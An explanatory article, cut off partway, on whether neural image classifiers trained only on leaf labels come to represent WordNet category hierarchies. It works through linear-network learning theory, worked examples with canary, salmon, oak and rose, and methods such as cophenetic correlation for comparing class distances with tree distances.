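# Do classifiers trained only on the most specific labels learn a hierarchy of concepts, and can it be read from their internals?

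## Leaf labels, category trees and the question

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer uses weights to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, and training adjusts those weights using labelled examples. The labels are usually specific, such as "beagle" for a dog or "tabby" for a cat. The training data doesn't record that a beagle is a dog, or that beagles and tabbies are both animals.

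Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, point out that a child hears both "dog" and "Dalmatian" for the same animal, and that the shared word helps the child group breeds that look unlike one another. The usual training labels, by contrast, give only the breed. It is an open question whether a network trained on such labels still organises its internal activity by broader categories. The answer affects how far anyone can explain the network's decisions in terms that people use.

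### From photograph to class scores

An image classifier sorts photographs into classes such as beagle, tabby and airliner. Each photograph enters the network as a grid of colour values. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter responds to a certain pattern. After many layers, the network has reduced the photograph to a single list of numbers, called the penultimate layer because it comes just before the class scores. In Inception-v3, the network that Peterson and colleagues examined, this list has 2,048 numbers.

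Write $h(x)$ for the list that the network computes from image $x$. The final step is simple. Each class $i$ has its own weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, and its score is $s_i = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

All the information the network uses to tell a beagle from an airliner must pass through $h(x)$, so the penultimate layer is the natural place to look for broader categories. The simplest summary of a class at any layer is its class mean, the average of the layer's activity over all examples of the class. We can then check whether the beagle mean is closer to the tabby mean than to the airliner mean.

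### ImageNet and WordNet

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose categories come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets, called "synsets", and links the sets to one another (Miller, 1995). The relevant link here is "is a kind of". A sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant, so a sugar maple is also a plant. *A Novel Approach to Document Classification using WordNet* (2015) traces the chain for "dog" through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal. Every noun chain ends at the same root, "entity". The chains for beagle and tabby meet among the mammals, while the chain for airliner joins them only among very general synsets near the root. A superclass is any category in these chains that contains several leaf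 classes, such as "dog" or "animal".

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard training set, a selection from ImageNet. Since 2012 it has had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images in each. The organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another, which means that "dog" cannot be a class because "beagle" is one. Some of the 1,000 classes have finer subdivisions in the full ImageNet, which covers 21,841 synsets, but the organisers ignored these. A leaf label is therefore the most specific category that a training example receives, which may not be the most specific one that exists. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge*, assembled the WordNet hierarchy above the 1,000 classes and got 1,860 nodes, so 860 broader categories never appear as labels.

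The selected categories are spread unevenly across the tree. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and they count 120 breeds in total. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118, and finds only three classes in the "person" branch: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A finding about "person" as a superclass can therefore draw on only three leaf classes, compared with more than a hundred for "dog".

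WordNet is not strictly a tree, because a synset can have several parents. Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, give the example of "dog", which falls under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Researchers deal with this by pruning the graph to a tree, or by listing superclasses and ignoring everything between them and the leaf labels. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) takes the second approach. It fixes 55 broad synsets, including plant, tool and vehicle, and gives each ImageNet class all of those that lie above it. So when someone reports that a network has learned "the hierarchy", readers need to know which one, because researchers had to choose it.

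### A loss with no tree in it

Training lowers a number, the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the label. The label enters as a one-hot target $q$, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other 999. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\log p_y$$

where $y$ is the correct class. All the terms for wrong classes drop out, because each of them has a zero in front.

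Suppose that a network sees a beagle and gives "beagle" a probability of 0.3. The loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ whether the remaining 0.7 goes to "tabby" or to "airliner", even though "airliner" is a much worse mistake. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong class's score equals that class's predicted probability, so training pushes down the tabby score in the first case as hard as the airliner score in the second. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) describes this set-up as "agnostic of relationships between classes". Flat training means training on leaf labels alone with such a loss.

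More generally, Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao (2023), in *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy*, note that permuting the class labels does not affect supervised classification. Suppose the classes are numbered from 1 to 1,000 and we shuffle the numbers with a permutation $\pi$, so that every image of class $i$ is now labelled $\pi(i)$. If we take any network for the old numbering and move its final weights for class $i$ to position $\pi(i)$, each image receives the same probability for its correct class as before, so the total loss is identical. Every solution to the old problem therefore also solves the new one, with its internal activity $h(x)$ unchanged. This would not hold if the loss contained a rule that class 7 belongs near class 12, because the shuffle could give those numbers to other classes.

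The class names have no effect on flat training either. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) observes that ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. In flat training they are two positions in a list.

There is an objection to all this. A network that is confident of "beagle" must also, in sum, be confident of "animal". If $p(\text{animal})$ is the total probability of all the animal classes, and $p(\text{dog})$ the total for the dogs, the loss for a beagle splits exactly along the tree:

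$$-\log p(\text{beagle}) = -\log p(\text{animal}) - \log p(\text{dog} \mid \text{animal}) - \log p(\text{beagle} \mid \text{dog})$$

The same identity holds for every possible tree, including one that gives beagles and airliners a branch of their own, so it doesn't show that the network gets credit for the real broad categories in particular. Bertinetto and colleagues use the split to build a loss that does depend on the hierarchy, by giving its terms unequal weights. When all the weights equal one, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy and no longer depends on the tree. Zeng and colleagues sort handwritten digits into odd and even, which puts 1 nearer to 3 than to 2. Oddness isn't visible in the shape of a digit, yet the flat loss fits this tree as well as any other. *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, or *NBDT* (2020), points out that cross-entropy trains a network to separate the leaf classes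 but not the broader nodes above them.

For contrast, here is a target that does contain a tree. Bertinetto and colleagues replace the one-hot target for a correct class $C$ with "soft labels", which give every class $A$ a share:

$$q_A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

The distance $d(A,C)$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor of the two classes, divided by the height of the whole tree, and $\beta$ sets how fast the shares decrease with distance. The target for a beagle photograph now puts more weight on "tabby" than on "airliner". Shuffling the class numbers without shuffling the tree to match would change the training problem.

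The competition also stopped using the hierarchy in its scoring in 2012. In earlier years the organisers had reported a hierarchical error alongside simpler measures, because they considered confusing two breeds of dog less harmful than confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it after finding that it ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler measures.

### Why a hierarchy might appear anyway

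Renaming the classes changes the labels but not the photographs. Beagles and tabbies still both have fur, two eyes, a muzzle and four legs, while airliners have none of these and usually appear against the sky. If a network develops filters that respond to fur, it can use them to score both beagle and tabby, and the two classes may end up with similar internal activity even though no label linked them. Any hierarchy in a network trained only on the most specific labels must come from the images, together with the network's design and the way it is trained.

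In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found that the classes ImageNet classifiers mixed up fell into WordNet's groups. They were surprised to learn afterward that the classifiers' training had made no use of the hierarchy. Peterson and colleagues looked at the penultimate layer of Inception-v3 and found dogs scattered over several separate clusters, with no clear hierarchy overall. These findings may not conflict, because Alsallakh and colleagues studied the networks' answers, while Peterson and colleagues studied internal activity, which they judged by eye from a two-dimensional projection and a clustering diagram.

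### Four claims

The statement that a network "has learned that beagles are animals" can mean at least four things. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. Related classes lie close together: the beagle mean is nearer to the tabby mean than to the airliner mean. An observer could then recover groups of related classes from distances alone.
2. A superclass can be decoded: a simple classifier that receives only the internal activity can tell animals from everything else. An observer could then work out that a photograph shows an animal without seeing the photograph.
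3. A superclass has its own feature: some single quantity in the internal activity, such as one weighted sum of its numbers, is high for animals in general and exists alongside whatever marks out beagles or tabbies. An observer could then point to that quantity and read it as "animal".
4. The network uses that feature: lowering it takes probability away from beagle, tabby and the other animal classes together. An observer could then give "it registered an animal" as part of the reason for a decision, and predict what would happen if it had not.

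The claims are ordered by how much each one asserts about how the network works, but a later claim can hold even when an earlier one fails. If all thousand class means were equally far apart, as the theory of neural collapse predicts for the end of a long training run, closeness would fail and a decoder could still succeed. Decoding is also fairly easy, because anyone can add up the predicted probabilities of the animal classes in any accurate classifier and get a serviceable animal detector, whatever the classifier's internal organisation. A paper that demonstrates only closeness or decoding therefore lacks the evidence for the stronger claim that the network "has the concept of an animal".

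### Edges, parts and objects

Descriptions of neural networks often mention a hierarchy of composition, which is different from a hierarchy of categories. On this familiar account, filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later filters respond to parts such as ears or wheels, and the last layers respond to whole objects. This doesn't settle whether a network also learns the wider categories to which those objects belong. WordNet keeps the two relations separate. In Miller's examples, a brim is a part of a hat, whereas a maple is a kind of tree. Likewise, an ear is part of a beagle, while "dog" is a wider category that includes beagles.

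A network can also learn a hierarchy of parts without learning a hierarchy of categories. It could build its objects from edges and parts and still finish with a thousand class means at equal distances, with nothing that corresponds to "dog" or "animal". The two hierarchies may even run in opposite directions. Alsallakh and colleagues report that early layers already separate broad groups of classes quite well, and that the detectors for individual classes are in the later layers. If the two hierarchies were the same, "animal" would appear in a layer after "beagle", but "beagle" is already an output of the last layer. Finding edge filters at the bottom of a network and dog-face filters near the top is therefore evidence about composition, and neither supports nor weakens any of the four claims.

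## How a hierarchy can arise when the labels contain none

Leaf labels contain no hierarchy, so training would have to draw one from the photographs. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a network to explain why children generally tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. The network is simple enough that we can work out its whole course of training on paper. It forms a hierarchy, but its targets already contain one, so the result doesn't directly apply to a classifier trained only on leaf labels. Two changes to the example show what still applies.

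### The deep linear network

The network has two weight matrices. The first, $W^1$, turns an input list $x$ into hidden activity $h = W^1 x$. The second, $W^2$, turns the hidden activity into an output $\hat{y} = W^2 h$. The network has no softmax or other nonlinear step, so it computes $\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same thing, but using two changes how the network learns.

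Training reduces the squared error $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$ between the target $y$ and the output, in many small steps. Saxe and colleagues average these steps over the whole training set and get two equations:

$$\tau \frac{dW^1}{dt} = (W^2)^T\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2 W^1 \Sigma^x\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW^2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2 W^1 \Sigma^x\right)(W^1)^T$$

The training data appear only in two tables. $\Sigma^{yx}$ is the average of $y x^T$ and records which targets go with which inputs. $\Sigma^x$ is the average of $x x^T$ and records how the input numbers vary together. The bracket is the part of the association that the network doesn't yet reproduce, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. Each weight matrix changes at a rate that depends on the other, so a network that starts with tiny weights learns very slowly at first.

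The next step is to break $\Sigma^{yx}$ into separate patterns with a standard tool, the singular value decomposition:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T$$

Each term is a mode, which pairs a pattern across the inputs, $v^\alpha$, with a pattern across the targets, $u^\alpha$. The singular value $s_\alpha$ gives the mode's strength. For example, one mode might place animals at one end of a scale and plants at the other, and pair that scale with the properties on which they differ. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reviews the method and explains that its purpose is to split a problem with interacting weights into several one-dimensional problems.

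Saxe and colleagues make the decisive assumption that the inputs are uncorrelated, so $\Sigma^x$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), where this analysis first appeared, makes the same assumption and notes that $\Sigma^{yx}$ then contains all the information about the data that learning uses.

With small starting weights, each mode now grows almost independently of the others. Suppose that the first layer carries a mode with strength $c$ and the second layer carries it with strength $d$. Then $\tau\, dc/dt = d(s - cd)$ and $\tau\, dd/dt = c(s - cd)$. Small random weights keep $c$ and $d$ roughly equal, so the total strength $a = cd$ obeys

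$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the strength at the start. The curve is S-shaped: almost flat, then a fast rise, then level at $s$. To go from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of the final value takes a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

Learning time is therefore of order $1/s$. If one mode is twice as strong as another, the network learns it in about half the time, ignoring the slowly changing logarithm. A network with a single weight matrix instead takes time $\tau \ln(s/\epsilon)$, without the $1/s$ in front, so it learns all its modes at nearly the same time.

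In the hidden layer, the same solution gives item $i$ the coordinate $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\, v_i^\alpha$ along mode $\alpha$, up to a rotation that leaves all distances unchanged. The square root appears because the mode's strength $a_\alpha$ is the product of equal contributions from the two layers. All the items start near zero and move apart along one distinction after another as the modes grow.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

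Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with four items and a table of their properties. In their simulation the table covers seven properties, with a 1 where an item has the property:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
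| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four items share one property, and each branch and each item also has one property of its own. The input is a one-hot vector that only identifies the item.

The modes can be found from a table that counts the properties each pair of items shares. Each item has three properties, so it shares three with itself, two with the other member of its branch, and one with each item in the other branch. The animal-versus-plant pattern assigns $+1$ to each animal and $-1$ to each plant. Weighted this way, the canary's row of counts adds up to $3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$. This is the pattern's eigenvalue, the factor by which the table stretches it. The eigenvalue is $3 - 2 = 1$ for canary versus salmon, also 1 for oak versus rose, and $3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7$ for the pattern that treats all four items alike. The singular values are the square roots of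 these eigenvalues. Up to a common constant factor, the strengths are therefore about 2.65 for the shared pattern, 1.73 for animal versus plant, and 1 for each finer distinction.

With these values and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the formula for learning time gives about $3.8\tau$ for what all four items share, $5.6\tau$ for the difference between animals and plants, and $9.2\tau$ for the finer differences. Between the last two times, the network mistakenly raises its estimate that a salmon can fly, because it already treats the salmon as an animal, one of the two animals can fly, and the mode that separates them hasn't yet grown. The estimate falls again as that mode grows.

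Saxe and colleagues extend the argument from four items to larger trees. Each property starts at the root as a coin flip and passes down the branches, with a small chance of switching at each step, so items that split late have more in common. They prove that the modes follow the branches of the tree and that broader distinctions have larger singular values. They call the broad-to-fine order an "inevitable consequence of deep learning dynamics" for data with a hierarchical structure.

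The same analysis includes an exception to the broad-to-specific order. The eigenvalue for a category is an item's total similarity to the members of its own category minus its total similarity to the members of a sibling category. If sibling categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, have opposite properties, the eigenvalue for the middle distinction rises and the one for the broad distinction falls, so the network can learn the middle level first.

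All of this depends on the rows for "can move" and "has roots". Canary and salmon share the target "can move", which gives the network information about what they have in common. An ImageNet classifier never receives a target that beagle and tabby share. The inputs in this example, however, contain no hierarchy, because the one-hot code for a canary is no more similar to the code for a salmon than to the code for an oak.

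### One-hot targets with uncorrelated inputs

Suppose we replace the seven properties with leaf labels and keep the inputs the same. The table becomes a four-by-four identity matrix, with a 1 for each item's own label. The singular values are now all equal, so every mode grows along the same curve.

When all modes are equally strong, one that groups canary with oak against salmon with rose describes the data as well as one that separates animals from plants. In the hidden layer, the four items move away from zero together, and at every moment they are all equally far from one another, so the network never forms a hierarchy. If flat training really did give a network unrelated inputs, the theory would predict that the network does not learn broader categories.

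### One-hot targets with correlated inputs

Photographs of related classes share visible features, so the inputs of an image classifier are correlated. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues say that learning from correlated inputs has received little attention in this line of theory, though they give the formula for a class of such cases. The numbers for the four items from here on were calculated for this reference and are not published results.

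Let the similarity of two inputs be the product $x_i \cdot x_j$. Set it to 1 for an item with itself, 0.6 for two items in the same branch and 0.2 for two items in different branches:

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the same patterns as before. Animal versus plant has eigenvalue $1 + 0.6 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 1.2$. Canary versus salmon has $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and so does oak versus rose. The pattern that all four share has $1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2$. Each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along its pattern, so the distinction between animals and plants has three times the variance of either finer distinction.

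Call the eigenvalue $\kappa$. We can write each input as a sum over the patterns, $x_i = \sum_\alpha \sqrt{\kappa_\alpha}\, v_i^\alpha e_\alpha$, where the $e_\alpha$ are directions at right angles in the input space. With one-hot targets, and leaving out a common factor of one quarter that only changes the unit of time, the two tables become

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha \sqrt{\kappa_\alpha}\, v^\alpha e_\alpha^T, \qquad \Sigma^x = \sum_\alpha \kappa_\alpha\, e_\alpha e_\alpha^T$$

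Each mode therefore has strength $s = \sqrt{\kappa}$, even though the targets are one-hot. It also has a second number, $d = \kappa$, for the size of the input along that direction (this $d$ is unrelated to the layer strength above). The growth equation needs both:

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - d\,a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Rubruck and colleagues give this solution, which uses the same pair of quantities as *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024). They prove that it holds whenever the similarity matrices of the inputs and the targets commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. This condition holds here because the similarity matrix of one-hot targets is the identity, which commutes with every matrix.

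The network learns the broad mode at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{1.2} \approx 1.10$ and each finer mode at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. It therefore learns the broad mode about 1.7 times as fast, and this difference comes entirely from the inputs.

At the end of training each mode reaches $a = s/d = 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is 0.91 for animal versus plant and 1.58 for the finer distinctions. The finer modes end up larger because the network has to amplify them. A canary and a salmon differ only slightly in the input, yet their targets differ as much as those of a canary and an oak. The variance along a mode is $\kappa$ in the input, $a\kappa = \sqrt{\kappa}$ in the hidden layer and $a^2\kappa = 1$ in the output. Dividing the broad value by the fine value gives the last row of this table:

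| Targets and inputs | Broad-to-fine ratio in the input | In the hidden layer after training | In the output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties, uncorrelated inputs | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| One-hot targets, uncorrelated inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot targets, correlated inputs | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The hidden layer looks the same in the top and bottom rows, so someone who examined only the trained hidden layer could not tell whether its hierarchy came from the targets or from the inputs. In both cases its structure is partway between that of the inputs and that of the targets. A network trained on property targets builds up a hierarchy that the inputs lack, while one trained on leaf labels starts with a hierarchy in the inputs and has to remove it by the output.

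A one-layer network also learns the broad distinction first when its inputs are correlated. In Rubruck and colleagues' formula for this case, the speed at which the network learns a mode depends on $d$ rather than $s$, so it learns the broad mode three times as fast. Flat training therefore doesn't need depth to produce this order of learning, but a one-layer network has no hidden activity in which to look for concepts.

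### The middle of training

The final ratio of 1.73 is lower than the ratio of 3 in the input, but the network's ratio doesn't move steadily from 3 to 1.73. The following table shows how the network changes over time when both modes start at a strength of 0.0001, the value in Saxe and colleagues' simulation. Time is in units of $\tau$, and the last three columns show the network's output for a canary.

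| Time | Animal vs plant, share learned | Canary vs salmon, share learned | Broad-to-fine ratio in the hidden layer | Output for "canary" | Output for "salmon" | Output for "oak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 41% | 1% | 72 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 98% | 11% | 15 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 100% | 61% | 2.8 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
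| 12 | 100% | almost 100% | 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At time 6 the network has almost completely ruled out the plants but barely distinguishes a canary from a salmon. Its "salmon" output for a canary input rises to about 0.46 and then returns to zero, much as the belief that salmon can fly came and went in the original example. If we stopped training at time 6, the errors would follow the category tree, even though none of the labels was "animal".

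The height of the peak depends on the starting weights. Starting weights of 0.01 give a maximum ratio of about 11 instead of 72, and smaller ones give higher peaks without limit. The timing also depends slightly on the starting weights. With starting weights of 0.0001, the broad mode is half learned at time 4.2 and the finer ones at 7.6. The ratio of these times is 1.8, and it approaches 1.73 as the starting weights shrink.

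The network learns the pattern that all four items share before it learns either distinction, because that pattern has the largest eigenvalue. On its own, the pattern gives every class an output of 0.25 for every item. Rubruck and colleagues prove that linear networks with bias terms (constants added to a layer, like the $b_i$ in a classifier's scores) learn the average target first, and they find the same early phase in convolutional networks. Correlations in the inputs can produce this phase even without bias terms.

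So the model predicts that under flat training, a hierarchy comes from the inputs, is strongest partway through training, and has partly flattened by the end. Whether image classifiers learn in this order has to be measured. The theory of neural collapse predicts that long training removes the hierarchy altogether.

### A published law for the endpoint

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, reach a matching result in a different way. Their items combine two independent factors, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measure the direction from circle to square separately for red and blue items, then take the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means that "square" has the same direction in both colours. The cosine matters for decoding a superclass because, as they show, a probe trained on red shapes makes fewer errors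 on blue ones as the cosine rises.

In a two-layer linear network, they find that the final cosine is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the variance of the inputs along the pattern that breaks the parallel, divided by their variance along the shape distinction, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the targets. The hidden layer thus depends on the geometric mean of the two ratios, $\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}$.

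The law for two crossed factors also applies to the four-item tree, although crossed factors are not a tree. The tree's two finer modes have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is also a mode, including the one that sets canary and rose against salmon and oak. With animal versus plant in place of shape, $\nu_x = 0.4/1.2 = 1/3$, and one-hot targets give $\nu_y = 1$. The directions from oak to canary and from rose to salmon have a cosine of 0.5 in the input. After training, their cosine in the hidden layer is 0.27, both by the law and by direct computation from the solution above. Partway through training, when the broad-to-fine ratio is 72, the cosine is about 0.97. In this model, an animal detector fitted on canary and oak would therefore transfer much better to salmon and rose in the middle of training than at the end.

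Yang and colleagues also prove that the cosine overshoots its final value if it starts below that value and the main distinction dominates the data. With very small starting weights, it can stay near 1 for a long time. They call this state metastable and point out that it would look permanent on any fixed training schedule. A clear hierarchy in a trained classifier may therefore be the lasting outcome of flat training, or it may mean that training stopped early. In small convolutional networks trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, they found that larger starting weights did lower the cosine's maximum.

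### More layers and more classes

The two-layer, four-item case may give the wrong impression of a real classifier, which has many layers and perhaps a thousand classes. Yang and colleagues extend their law to a linear network with $L$ hidden layers. For one-hot targets, their formula reduces to a simple rule for the broad-to-fine variance ratio $r$ in hidden layer $\ell$ after training:

$$r_\ell = (r_{\text{input}})^{\,1 - \ell/(L+1)}$$

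With an input ratio of 3 and one hidden layer, this gives the hidden layer a ratio of 1.73. With ten hidden layers, the first has a ratio of 2.7 and the last has 1.1. Yang and colleagues stress that depth strengthens the alignment of concepts, provided the targets are better aligned than the inputs. Leaf labels are less aligned than the inputs, so depth weakens the hierarchy in the last hidden layer. If this holds in real classifiers, the last hidden layer is the worst hidden layer to search for broad categories after long training. That would fit Alsallakh and colleagues' report that early layers already separate broad groups of classes.

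One effect of adding classes to each branch is that the network learns the broad distinction faster, because every class in the branch contributes to it. If the similarities stay at 0.6 and 0.2 but each branch has 60 classes, the eigenvalue for the broad distinction rises to $1 + 59 \times 0.6 - 60 \times 0.2 = 24.4$, while those for the finer distinctions stay at 0.4. The network then learns the broad distinction almost eight times as fast as the finer ones. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, so a network should learn "dog" considerably faster than the concept for a branch with three classes.

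The hierarchy is less clear in the distances between classes. In the input, the squared distance between classes from different branches is twice that between classes from the same branch, whatever the number of classes. In the hidden layer after training, this ratio is 1.37 with two classes per branch and only 1.11 with 60. It is smaller because the broad distinction is a single direction whose variance is spread over all the classes, while the finer distinctions have many directions whose contributions to the distance add up. Related classes are still closer together, but a measurement based on pairs of classes could easily miss the difference.

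### What the model leaves out

The layers of real classifiers apply a nonlinear function to each number, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) try to avoid the details by assuming only that the network is large and flexible enough to act like an arbitrary smooth function. They follow two data points that are close together in the hidden layer. If the weights start small, the final squared distance between the points in that layer is proportional to the distance between their inputs times the distance between their targets. One-hot targets for different classes are all equally far apart, so on this account too the inputs determine which classes end up close.

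With two fitted constants, the theory tracks the learning curves of 20-layer networks with various nonlinearities and architectures, trained on two points. For the four items, it predicts that squared distances across branches are 1.41 times those within a branch, close to the linear model's 1.37. With 60 classes per branch, it still predicts 1.41, but the linear model predicts 1.11. Two points in isolation can't represent the competition among many classes, so the agreement for four items is weak support for applying the formula to ImageNet. van Rossem and Saxe also show that when the starting weights are large, the final distances depend on the inputs and the random start, and hardly at all on the targets. Such a network could preserve a hierarchy already present in the photographs without having learned anything about it.

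Yang and colleagues find that networks with a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity behave much like linear ones, while in ReLU networks the hidden layer depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. This suggests a ReLU classifier would keep more of the hierarchy present in its inputs than the linear model predicts, although their ReLU results depend on a symmetry between the two factors that a category tree doesn't have. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026), another recent theory of nonlinear networks, uses "hierarchical" in a different sense. It describes networks that first learn the constant part of a function, then the linear part and then the nonlinear parts. This hierarchy of mathematical components has no bearing on whether beagles and tabbies share a category.

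The calculation above also assumes that all inputs in a class are identical. Photographs of beagles differ, and in the linear model this variation helps to preserve a hierarchy. Suppose that inputs within a class vary randomly and equally in all directions, by an amount that adds 0.4 to every $d$. The finer distinctions then have as much noise as signal, so a linear network learns a weaker response to them. The final broad-to-fine ratio for the class means is 2.6 in the hidden layer and 2.25 in the output, instead of 1.73 and 1. A nonlinear network may be able to remove much of this variation before the last layer, which would lower the ratios again.

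Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a similar effect here. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of all squared weights shrinks each mode in the output from 1 to $1 - \lambda/\sqrt{\kappa}$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the broad mode keeps 73% of its size and the finer ones 53%, and the ratio in the hidden layer is 2.4. The network needs larger weights for distinctions that are faint in the input, so the penalty shrinks those more. The model also uses squared error, which has a finite best solution, rather than cross-entropy, which on separable classes keeps decreasing as the scores grow.

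Finally, the similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 are invented. Pictures of a canary on a branch and a salmon in a river may have almost no pixels in common, so for the example to describe an image classifier, $x$ must stand for the activity of earlier layers, after filters for features such as eyes have made the two animals more alike. In a real classifier, those layers are learning at the same time, whereas the model keeps its inputs fixed. The model can explain how training treats a hierarchy of similarities once the early layers provide one, but not why they would provide it or why it would match the categories in WordNet.

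## Closeness between related classes

The four-item model used invented similarities between classes, but in a real classifier researchers have to measure them. The weakest of the four claims is that related classes lie close together. If it holds, the whole pattern of distances between classes should follow their distances in the category tree. One close pair of related classes is poor evidence for this, because every network has a closest pair.

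### Measuring the match

The researcher picks a layer, often the penultimate one, computes the class means, and records the distance between every pair of means in a table called a distance matrix. The researcher then compares this table with a second one, which holds the distances between the same classes in the tree, for example the number of "is a kind of" links on the shortest path.

In a small example tree, beagle and tabby are under "animal", and airliner and container ship are under "vehicle". The path from beagle to tabby goes through "animal" and has two links. The path from beagle to airliner goes through the root and has four. Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers, and the class means are (0, 0) for beagle, (0, 3) for tabby, (4, 0) for airliner and (4, 3) for container ship.

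| Pair | Distance in the tree | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle, tabby | 2 | 3 |
| Airliner, container ship | 2 | 3 |
| Beagle, airliner | 4 | 4 |
| Tabby, container ship | 4 | 4 |
| Beagle, container ship | 4 | 5 |
| Tabby, airliner | 4 | 5 |

The cophenetic correlation compares the two columns. With $t_{ij}$ for tree distances, $d_{ij}$ for network distances and bars for averages over all pairs, it is

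$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)(d_{ij}-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2\,\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the points for all pairs fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The example gives $4/\sqrt{5.33 \times 4} \approx 0.87$.

We can check whether 0.87 is high by shuffling the class names among the four means. There are only three ways to sort four classes into two pairs. The correct pairing gives 0.87, pairing beagle with airliner gives 0, and pairing beagle with container ship gives −0.87. One shuffle in three therefore scores as high as the real names, so a test with four classes can't establish the claim, however high the score. With ten classes, there are 126 ways to form two groups of five, so a top score is much less likely to occur by chance.

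With more classes, researchers draw the shuffles at random. *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (2023) compares a network's internal symbols for image classes with word vectors of the class names, and recalculates the coefficient on 1,000 shuffles. A test of class distances has to shuffle whole classes rather than individual distances. ImageNet's 1,000 classes produce 499,500 pairs, and treating these as independent observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

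### A clustering algorithm always returns a tree

Many studies present a tree instead of a correlation. The usual algorithm starts with each class as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The result is a dendrogram, a branching diagram in which the height of each join is the distance between the two clusters merged there. *Transfer of View-manifold Learning to Similarity Perception of Novel Objects* (2017) defines a new distance between two items as the height at which they first fall into the same cluster, and uses it to compare networks' trees with one based on human similarity judgements.

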